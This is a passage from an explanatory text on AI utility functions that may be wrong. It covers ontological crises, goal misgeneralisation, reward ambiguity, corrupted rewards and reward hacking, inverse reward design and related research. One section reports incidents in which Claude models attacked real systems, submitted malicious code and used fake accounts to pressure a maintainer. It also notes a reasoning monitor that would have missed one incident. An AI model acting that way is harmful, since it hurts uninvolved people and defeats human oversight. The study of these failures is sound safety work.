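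A utility function can score an outcome only if the agent can describe that outcome in the terms the function uses. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents that replace their ontology, the set of things and states in their model of the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. If its new model doesn't contain atoms, the agent can't tell how much utility any state has. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

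Defining utility by what the agent observes would avoid the problem, since its senses stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually care about the world itself, and an agent that values only its observations may manipulate them, as some agents did with the delusion box.

Instead, de Blanc translates states of the new model into states of the old one. The translation, φ, gives each new state s a probability of corresponding to each old state o. The utility of the new state is then the average utility of the old ones, weighted by these probabilities:

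new utility of s = sum over all o of φ(o given s) × old utility of o.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a translation between the old and new models that lets either model replace the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should be true in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. A computer program adds up the mismatches and searches for the translations, one in each direction, that minimize the total.

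De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The best translation matches each end with the same end in the old model, and the new middle square with each of the two old inner squares about half the time. The agent therefore gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

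The method also works for finer distinctions. If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same translation would give the five new squares utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the agent's senses and possible actions have to stay the same. Finding a translation between large models would take too much computation. Even for the corridor, the program found several solutions, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs.

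*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition, in which a linear translation must turn one ontology's description exactly into the other's. De Blanc's method only has to find the closest match, so it can always produce an answer, though it may be a poor one.

A deeper limitation is that the method preserves the structure of the old model, which may not be what the agent's designer cared about. Suppose the right end of the corridor turns out to be two places that look and behave the same to the agent, but in one of them the agent would harm a person by standing there. Both places would match the old right end, so the method would assign both a utility of 1. The old function can't distinguish them because its designer didn't know there were two places.

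In this case, a better world model causes the problem. If the agent had never learned quantum physics, it would have kept a usable utility function, although it might have been worse at controlling the temperature. The agent can't find out from further learning which features of the old concept mattered. It may still help that both models describe the same world, which De Blanc expects to make them similar. Translating the utility function is easier after a small correction, such as one extra square, than after a new theory of physics.

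### Goals that coincide only in training

An agent that learns by trial and error can acquire the wrong goal even if its reward is correct in every state. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training.

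The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had required the same behaviour throughout training, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a loss of ability in which the agent wanders around or gets stuck. Under their definition, the agent earns low reward in the new environment, and the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour there better than a policy without a goal does. This can happen only if training is varied enough to teach skills that work elsewhere, and if some other goal correlates with the intended one in training but not in the new environment.

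It can be hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The training reward was equally consistent with valuing the colour or the shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designer intended.

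In a third experiment, an agent learned to value a means as an end. It got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had no use for the extra keys, and collecting them delayed its reward.

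More recent work has found the same pattern in other agents that learn from reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal require the same behaviour with levels where they don't. The agents performed well when the goals agreed. When the goals differed, agents that scored poorly on the intended goal tended to score well on the proxy, although the researchers never used the proxy in training. This suggests that the agents kept their skills but pursued a different goal.

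The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a similar failure could arise in agents built on language models. Training on feedback may reward work that only looks correct. Over a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone notices. This mechanism is plausible, but the survey's account is weaker evidence than the coin experiment, which separated the two goals and showed which one the agent pursued. The hollow implementations are also inconclusive, because the checker accepted them and the agents may have learned to do exactly what was rewarded.

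A better world model isn't enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a result that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the true causes and effects there. But that result takes the agent's utility function as given. The paper points out that an agent can learn how the world works and still adopt a goal that departs from the training objective in new situations. Better beliefs would help an agent that wanted the coin but failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place, whereas an agent that wanted to move right would only get better at moving right.

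More varied training helped the CoinRun agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it. Those levels helped because they rewarded getting the coin but not reaching the end, so the researchers had to know which two goals to separate.

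## Why the error is hard to recognise from the inside

Langosco and colleagues could see that the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal because they knew it was supposed to get the coin. The agent did not have this information. It tried to reach the right-hand end of the level and succeeded.

### Failed predictions and high scores

An agent can often discover a false belief because it leads to a failed prediction. A driver who wrongly believes that a petrol station is open will find out when she gets there. A wrong utility function doesn't cause failed predictions in this way. The agent predicts that an action will lead to a high-scoring outcome, the outcome happens, and it scores as highly as the agent expected. The boat in the lagoon had no reason to stop circling because it was getting its points.

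False beliefs can also go unnoticed, as the factory manager's did once output matched the prediction. The manager could have found this error by trying different hours, because output would then have differed from the prediction. But changing the hours could not have shown the manager that output was the wrong thing to want.

People sometimes notice that they have been pursuing the wrong thing, because how they feel gives them a second source of evidence. Someone may move abroad for the salary, but how they feel afterwards also depends on other things, such as whether they miss their friends. An agent that evaluates everything with a single function has nothing to check that function against. Even if the agent can read the function line by line, it can't tell from the text whether the designer would endorse it.

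### Even odds after 10,000 observations

An agent that doubts its utility function can consider several candidates, but evidence can only distinguish between them where they differ. Suppose Alice designed her robot for grass and dirt, and it is considering two utility functions.

| Terrain | Function A | Function B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirt | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | −1 | −1 |
| Lava | −100 | 0 |

The robot starts with even odds and watches which routes Alice chooses across grass and dirt. After each choice, it updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

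new odds = old odds × (probability of the choice if A is right ÷ probability if B is right).

Utility functions A and B predict the same choices in familiar situations, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. Odds that start even are still even after 10,000 observations. If A had made each observed choice 1% more probable than B did, the odds would be about 10⁴³ to 1 in favour of A.

A robot that started with different odds, such as 99 to 1 in favour of B, perhaps because B is simpler, would also keep those odds. Its excellent record on grass and dirt would not be evidence that it was right about lava.

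A few observations near lava would be far more useful. Suppose Alice has two equally long routes, one across lava and one across dirt. If A is right, she takes the dirt 99% of the time, and if B is right, she takes it half the time. Each time she chooses dirt, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of 1.98. After seven such choices, a robot that started at even odds reaches about 119 to 1 in favour of A, and a robot that started at 99 to 1 against A comes to slightly favour it.

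### What behaviour reveals

The robot is doing inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. They suggested picking the function that most clearly favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives, which is a sensible way to choose a candidate but adds no evidence that the candidate is right.

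Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions can't be distinguished using various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. Most kinds are enough to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. But many put no limit on the rewards in states that only become reachable in a new environment, and a small change in transition probabilities can make the ambiguity harmful even in familiar states.

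For example, suppose an action leads to place X or place Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 5 either way. A learner that can infer only the action's average reward might settle on 1,005 for X and −995 for Y, which also average 5. In the original environment, this mistake never affects a choice. If the probability of reaching X then rises to 0.6, the learner values the action at

0.6 × 1,005 − 0.4 × 995 = 205,

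although it is still worth 5. Skalse and colleagues proved that errors of this kind can give an action any value at all wherever the probabilities have changed. The result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do here. They suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity.

Asking people to compare clips of behaviour also leaves gaps. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the standard method can't detect a constant added to every reward, even though the constant can change the best policy. For example, a robot in a maze might be meant to get −1 per step until it finds the exit. Adding 2 to each step's reward never changes which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so people's choices fit +1 per step just as well. But a robot that gets +1 per step does best by never leaving the maze, when it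 was meant to hurry to the exit.

People's mistakes can make their comparisons more informative. Under a common formula, someone picks the better of two histories 73% of the time when the difference in total reward is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. A learner can therefore infer the size of the difference from how often the person makes mistakes, but could infer only the order from someone who never made one. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference requires unlimited data and mistakes that follow exactly the formula the learner assumes.

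### When the person may be irrational

Mistakes are much harder to handle if nobody knows what form they take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes the person's biases. If a man eats cake every evening, at least three such descriptions fit his behaviour.

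| His reward for eating cake | His planner |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | Chooses the act with the highest reward |
| Negative | Chooses the act with the lowest reward |
| Zero, like everything else | Makes him eat cake whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the man for longer doesn't help, because he would behave the same way under all three descriptions.

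Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the right explanation here by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so simplicity can't distinguish a man who pursues what he likes from one who pursues what he hates. The third description may be simpler than the truth, because it needs only the man's behaviour, while a realistic account would also need details about his biases. For example, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods in one experiment, and a full account would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

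The argument about reversed descriptions is a proof, provided they are written in a reasonable programming language. The claim that the true description is more complex than the false ones is a conjecture with informal support. An obvious objection is that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which they call "normative assumptions". An agent could use them too, but someone would have to supply them. Asking the man whether he is being rational wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even the order of the questions can change people's judgements about themselves.

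### The corrupt-reward model

An agent that receives rewards directly might seem to be in a better position than one that infers them from behaviour. But the rewards it receives may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with two rewards for each state s. The true reward R(s) is what the agent should maximise. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function C produces from the true one:

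observed reward = C(s, R(s)).

Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they are equal in states without corruption. The corruption may come from a software bug, a mistaken supervisor or a badly written reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

Everitt and colleagues proved a "No Free Lunch" theorem for this model. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that looks the same to the agent.

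1. Invert the true reward, so that each state in the mirror world has a true reward of 1 − R(s).
2. Adjust the corruption to cancel the inversion. Where the original function turns x into C(s, x), the new one turns x into C(s, 1 − x).
3. The observed reward in the mirror world is then C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C(s, R(s)). This is the same as before, so the agent behaves the same way in both worlds.
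4. If the agent's true rewards over t steps add up to G in the original world, they add up to t − G in the mirror world.
5. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the original world. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the highest possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
6. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

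The worst policy in the original world has regret M − m. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot can bake cakes or stand in the shower.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over 100 steps, a robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the original world and 80 in the mirror world. A robot that always showers has the reverse. A robot that splits its time equally has a regret of 40 in both, and no plan can get below 40 in both.

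The man who hates cake and always acts against his own interests is another such mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann use the theorem to show that an agent that makes no assumptions about a person's planner faces the same limit. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, it can't rule out regret half as large as the worst possible.

### When only a few states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because it allows any corruption at all, and the observed reward then has no connection to the true one. They then studied a much easier problem, in which only a few states are corrupt, there are no traps, and the agent can stay in any state. Good states are also plentiful, since at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5.

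A Bayesian agent that maximises observed reward can fail almost completely when just two states are corrupt. So can one that maximises true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it.

Suppose an agent visits 100 states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, then settles in its favourite, say the one that shows 1. The same observations fit a world where that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state that shows 0.01 has a true reward of 1. In that world, the agent loses 0.99 per step forever. With n states that might be corrupt, the loss can be 1 − 1/n per step, which grows with the number of states. An agent that distrusted perfect scores and chose the state showing 0.95 would be no safer, because that state could be the corrupt one instead.

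This is a worst case. If chance alone decided which two states were corrupt, the agent's favourite would be one of them only 2% of the time. But an agent that looks for high readings also tends to find broken sensors. Suppose 1 state in 1,000 truly has a reward of 1, and 1 in 100 shows 1 because of a fault. A state that shows 1 is then faulty about 91% of the time. An agent that knew these rates would be suspicious of a perfect score, but it can't learn them from its rewards alone. It observes each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt state's high reading.

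### Low error in training, high regret afterwards

Developers can check a learned reward function from the outside, against examples that people have judged, but a good result can be misleading. Suppose the learned reward is correct in every state but one, where it gives 100 instead of 0. If that state makes up one step in a million of the training data, the average error is only 0.0001 per step. An agent that can reach the state and stay there will do so, and will get a true reward of 0 per step even if it could have had 1 per step elsewhere. The average error weights each state by how often it appeared in training, but optimising the reward changes how often the agent visits each state.

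*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a few errors in a reward function can be enough to make a bad policy look best. The researchers built three faulty reward functions, each by adding a bonus to just three transitions between states. The best policies by these functions ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles by true reward, all below the experiment's reference policy at the 40th. The researchers chose the bonuses to produce bad policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur by accident.

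Language models that learn from human feedback can have a similar problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the learned reward into two parts:

reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature.

Suppose α is 0.7 and the spurious feature is a confident tone, scored 1 if the answer sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't. If acceptable answers in the training data usually sounded confident, this reward would predict people's judgements well. But a hesitant answer with an acceptability of 0.9 would get a reward of 0.63, while a confident one with an acceptability of 0.5 would get 0.65, so the model chooses the worse answer. The paper gives a case where training on a reward that had looked predictive lowers the share of acceptable answers.

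How much harm an error does also depends on how the agent optimises. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified form of the training used for language models, which gradually makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. An output that the model almost never produces has little influence on this process, so a wrong reward for it barely matters at first. The longer training lasts, the rarer the output has to be for this guarantee to hold. In the paper's bound, the maximum permitted probability is proportional to exp(−10B²T), where T is the training time and B measures the size of the numbers that describe each output. If B is 1, each extra unit of time makes that maximum about 22,000 times smaller, though the true limit may be less strict. A planner that compares all outcomes directly has no such protection, even at the start.

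Some reward errors help training. Shang and colleagues proved that a model trained on the true reward can stay near a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if it starts out more likely to produce that output than the best one. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a low reward can get the model past it.

A reward function can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the model's likely outputs have nearly equal rewards. Their lower bound on training time grows tenfold when the variance of those rewards falls to a thousandth of its previous value. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that an imperfect reward could give better results than the true one if it spread the outputs' rewards more widely.

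These findings concern progress within a limited amount of training, so they don't show that a wrong reward is safe to optimise without limit. They do show that a reward function's accuracy is not enough to predict the result. Developers also need to know which outputs the model is likely to produce at the start and how far training will move it from there.

### Which assumptions restore learning

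The Bayesian agents failed even with a limit on the number of corrupt states, but such a limit is enough when combined with independent checks. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward, provided it can observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be reliable or from more than 2q states, in which case the majority must be right. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that faults depend on where the agent is when it observes a reward, so it doesn't cover a person who gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

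Assumptions about how states resemble one another can also help. Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much information a designer has to convey, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit. If each of 1,000 unfamiliar states could be safe or unsafe independently, the designer would need 1,000 answers to classify them all. But if the states differ only in temperature, and the unsafe ones are those above some unknown threshold, answers to ten well-chosen questions are enough, because each can halve the number of possible thresholds.

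For people's behaviour, the missing assumption is about the planner. If a learner assumes that the man usually chooses what he likes, it can conclude that he likes cake. This assumption is reasonable for cake but much less so for cigarettes.

These assumptions make the problem solvable, but experience in familiar states can't confirm that they hold elsewhere. The temperature rule may fit every state the agent has seen and still fail in a new domain where something other than heat makes a state dangerous. The theorems therefore don't rule out learning the right utility function, but they imply that an agent has to get some of what it needs from outside its own rewards, whether from its designer, other people or a reliable check.

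### Treating the utility function as a hypothesis

An agent that is certain of its utility function has no use for such help, because nothing could change its view of what is worth having.

Suppose baking is certainly worth 0.8 per step, while showering is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. A robot that is certain showering is worth 1 goes straight to the shower and would give up nothing to ask anyone about it. A robot that knows the real probabilities bakes. If it could first ask a reliable person, it would expect

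0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9,

so the answer is worth 0.1 per step. If showering turns out to be worthless, the certain robot gets 0 per step and the uncertain one gets 0.8, even if it never had a chance to ask.

The uncertain agent can also estimate how much it might lose because of its doubt, even without probabilities. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the set of all reward functions that fit the evidence. They note that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of these functions and act as if it were correct. Their method chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the set.

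Alice's robot could apply this to its two functions. Suppose it gets 10 for the quick route across the lava, minus any penalty for lava, and 6 for the slower route around it.

| Route | Utility if A is right | Utility if B is right | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the lava | −90 | 10 | 96 |
| Around the lava | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A robot that picked B arbitrarily would risk losing 96, while one that took the cautious route would risk only 4. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss, here 4, the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. If it is too high, the agent knows before it acts that it needs more evidence. A robot that was certain of B would calculate a loss of 0 for crossing the lava, so it would get no warning.

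An agent can treat its utility function as a hypothesis and still fail because its evidence is ambiguous, as the second Bayesian agent did. Everitt and colleagues give another example, in which a robot tries to learn which of two rooms a person prefers. In room 2 the robot can let the person influence where they go next. It always sees the person trying to stay in room 2, yet half the time they end up in room 1. The person may prefer room 2 but succeed in staying only half the time. Or the person may prefer room 1 and succeed in going there half the time, while a fault makes the robot misread what they are doing. If the robot considers faults unlikely, it will conclude that the person prefers room 2 and stay there permanently. It can't get better evidence in room 1, because the person has no influence over where they go from there.

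An agent also can't allow for errors it hasn't thought of, just as the farmer couldn't allow for the fungus. Functions A and B give lava different utilities, so Alice's robot can tell that lava is risky. But if both give ice a utility of 0 when it should be −100, the robot will calculate that crossing ice has a worst-case loss of 0 and drive onto it.

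## Detecting a suspect utility function and acting while unsure

Alice's robot drives onto the ice because neither of its candidate utility functions penalises ice. It could still notice that it has never seen ice before. An agent can suspect that its utility function no longer fits when its surroundings are unlike anything it has encountered, or when the utility functions that fit its experience disagree about what to do next.

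### Unfamiliar surroundings and conflicting candidates

In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Armstrong (2020) describes an agent that looks for both signs. Its designers trained it to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only red object there. It is now in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. The agent notices the difference and lists the rewards that fit its training: reaching a red door, reaching any door, and reaching any red object. This maze has no red door, so only the other two rewards matter. One is for going to the blue door and the other is for going to the red window.

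The agent doesn't have to choose between the door and the window, because it can visit both. But training always ended when it reached the red door, so it also can't tell whether it should reach the right object or stay beside it. If nothing happens after it has visited both, only the rewards for staying beside an object still matter.

Suppose each step beside the right object is worth 1, and the right object is the door with probability 0.6 and the window with probability 0.4. Staying by the door is worth 0.6 per step on average. An agent that knew the answer would get 1, so an unsure agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 per step to ask. If each extra step beside the right object is worth less than the last, the agent should divide its time between the door and the window. For example, if spending a share x of its time beside the right object is worth √x, the best plan is to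 spend about 69% of the time by the door and the rest by the window, which is worth 0.72 on average.

This works only if the right reward is on the agent's list and has a reasonable probability. Armstrong adds that the agent must measure the candidates on comparable scales and know about any diminishing returns.

Novelty detection doesn't need a list of candidates, so it could stop the robot at the edge of the ice. Its weakness is false alarms, because most unfamiliar things are harmless. In the earlier lava example, the robot got 10 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, so it lost 4 by being cautious. If it loses 100 by crossing dangerous terrain, avoiding all unfamiliar terrain is worthwhile on average only if more than 4% of it is dangerous. Novelty detection also works only if the agent can observe what is different. The farmer's records left out temperature, so a hot season looked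 just like a cool one.

### Recognising a new domain and responding to it

An agent can have good evidence that it is in a new domain and still act as before. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation could harm real people.

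Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge it real. When the researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

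In a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with its task. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting the code, but caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found in simulated replays that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

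An agent can therefore recognise a new domain and still respond badly to it. The replays were simulations, so the models may behave differently elsewhere, but Opus 4.7 attacked a target it believed to be real during the incident itself. An agent's own account of its surroundings is also a poor basis for monitoring. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor too.

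### Inverse reward design

An agent that responds to novelty needs to know which parts of its utility function to doubt. Alice's reward gave lava no penalty, but she wrote it with only grass and dirt in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat her reward as evidence of what she wanted in those surroundings. They call this inverse reward design and compare it to conversation. If someone says that some apples are red, we usually infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

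The robot works out what Alice probably wanted as follows.

1. It recalls the environment Alice designed the reward for, which contained grass and dirt but no lava.
2. It works out how it would behave there under the reward she wrote, and under others she could have written.
3. For each reward she might have intended, it calculates how likely she would have been to write the one she did. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

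   probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × intended reward that the resulting behaviour earns).

The number β measures how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each possible reward is the one Alice intended.

Suppose Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot along a dirt path or one that sends it over a grassy shortcut, and she chose the first. If she wants to protect the grass, the dirt path is better for her by 2, and if she doesn't, the shortcut is better by 2. With β at 1, she would write the dirt-path reward with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A robot that started with even odds is now 88% confident that she wants to protect the grass.

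Neither path crosses lava, so the probability of a lava penalty doesn't change. A robot that read the reward literally would be certain that there was no penalty. Inverse reward design also keeps the robot unsure about ice, provided the robot can tell ice from other terrain and considers an ice penalty possible.

The robot must then account for its doubt when it plans. If it assigns a 1% probability to a lava penalty of 100, crossing the lava is worth 10 − 1 = 9 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible rewards and had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. It then avoids the lava if at least one reward in the sample includes the penalty.

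Worst-case planning also needs a sensible reference point. The same four numbers can favour either route, depending on where the zero is.

| Route | No lava penalty | Lava penalty of 100 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across, on the original scale | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Around, on the original scale | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Across, compared with going across | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Around, compared with going across | −4 | 96 | −4 |

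If the robot compares every route with crossing the lava, it will cross. The researchers tried three reference points, and the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. They think this was because the test maps resembled the training map. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it once for the whole route.

### What happened in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in grid worlds called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava and compared that with the count for a robot that took its reward literally.

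| What the robot could observe | Result with inverse reward design |
| --- | --- |
| A label for each terrain, including lava | Avoided lava reliably |
| Two sensors that had always agreed, until lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other | Went to the target that both sensors recognised |
| Fifty raw measurements per cell, with no label for lava | Similar to the results with labels |
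| The output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and the target | Entered lava much more often, as did the literal robot |

The classifier test is closest to Alice's original problem and gave the weakest results. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot evaluated it, so the robot had less reason to doubt its reward there.

Even when the method works, it makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would stay away from a giant pot of gold. If the lava were harmless, the robot would lose 4 on every trip by taking the detour. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

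The method also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of things the robot can measure. If the robot could measure only the amounts of red, green and blue in each terrain's colour, perhaps no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption by allowing any set of possible rewards for which Bayesian updating is feasible. The robot must also know which environments Alice had in mind, and the model doesn't account for the same mistake appearing throughout her design.

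More environments would provide more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes how to infer a common reward that explains the separate rewards a designer writes for each environment. Writing separate rewards is easier than writing one that works everywhere. In Alice's case, the method would help with lava only if at least one environment contained some.

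### Feedback from somewhere else

A robot that asks questions has to consider whether it can trust the answers it gets in its current state. In the corrupt-reward model of Everitt and colleagues, an ordinary agent can't check a state's faulty reward reading from another state. Decoupled feedback removes this limit by letting the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

Suppose the household robot is comparing two rooms, a kitchen and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. It knows that at most one room produces faulty readings. It reads 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen, and 1 for the shower while in the shower.

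| Possible true rewards | Rooms that must be faulty with ordinary feedback | Rooms that must be faulty if both rooms report kitchen 0, shower 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen 0, shower 0 | Shower | Both |
| Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Neither | Neither |
| Kitchen 1, shower 1 | Kitchen | Both |
| Kitchen 1, shower 0 | Both | Both |

Ordinary feedback leaves three of the four possibilities open, while decoupled feedback lets the robot be sure that the shower is better. If the feedback from the two rooms had conflicted, the robot would have needed feedback from a third room to determine which was right.

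Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of decoupled feedback. Stories can describe almost any state and may be available almost anywhere, so they allow many cross-checks. A supervisor can judge past or imagined situations while the agent is back in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Watching a person act is less helpful, because it mainly gives information about states that the person could soon reach. The researchers recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents.

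Once the agent has learned the true rewards, its average regret approaches 0, but it must first spend time collecting reports. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random. For 100 states, four actions and a distance of ten steps, it gives an upper limit on the collection time of about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. An agent that explored deliberately should need far fewer. Cross-checking also can't expose a mistake that the supervisor makes everywhere.

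### When the designer is wrong about the world

A designer can know exactly what they want and still write the wrong reward because they misunderstand the agent's surroundings. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer wants the agent to reach the safe state but has confused the switches. Any reward they think is right will make the agent press the wrong switch.

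The researchers conclude that there may be no single "true" reward to infer, which would rule out inverse reward design in such cases. But their example depends on rewarding the agent for pressing a switch. If the person could instead reward it for being in the safe state, the agent would press the switch that leads there, even though the person is wrong about which switch that is. The example therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that rewarding a means can fail when the designer is wrong about what it will achieve.

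The proposed solution is to work out what the person expected to happen. The agent finds every policy that would be best under the stated reward if the person's picture of the world were correct. States that all of these policies visit may be goals, and states that none of them visits may be forbidden. The agent then looks for a policy that, in the real world, visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If it can't find one, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict.

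In the person's model of how the switches work, the best policy reaches the safe state and never the unsafe one. The agent therefore looks for a way to do the same in the real world, and presses the other switch without having to ask.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, where the person had false beliefs about things like obstacles or doors. The method asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of grid, and took less than four minutes. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new method is guaranteed to violate none. The comparison was uneven because their version of inverse reward design left out its usual inference and couldn't ask questions.

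The guarantee also requires accurate answers and an accurate account of what the person believes, both of which the agent received in the tests. If the agent wrongly thinks that the person knows about a shortcut, it may assume they didn't mention it because they want to avoid it. A cautious agent may also take a long detour around states that the person never considered, without asking whether it needs to.

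### Quantilisation

When nobody can answer the agent's questions, it can reduce the damage from a wrong utility function by not pursuing that function too hard. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, called quantilisation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

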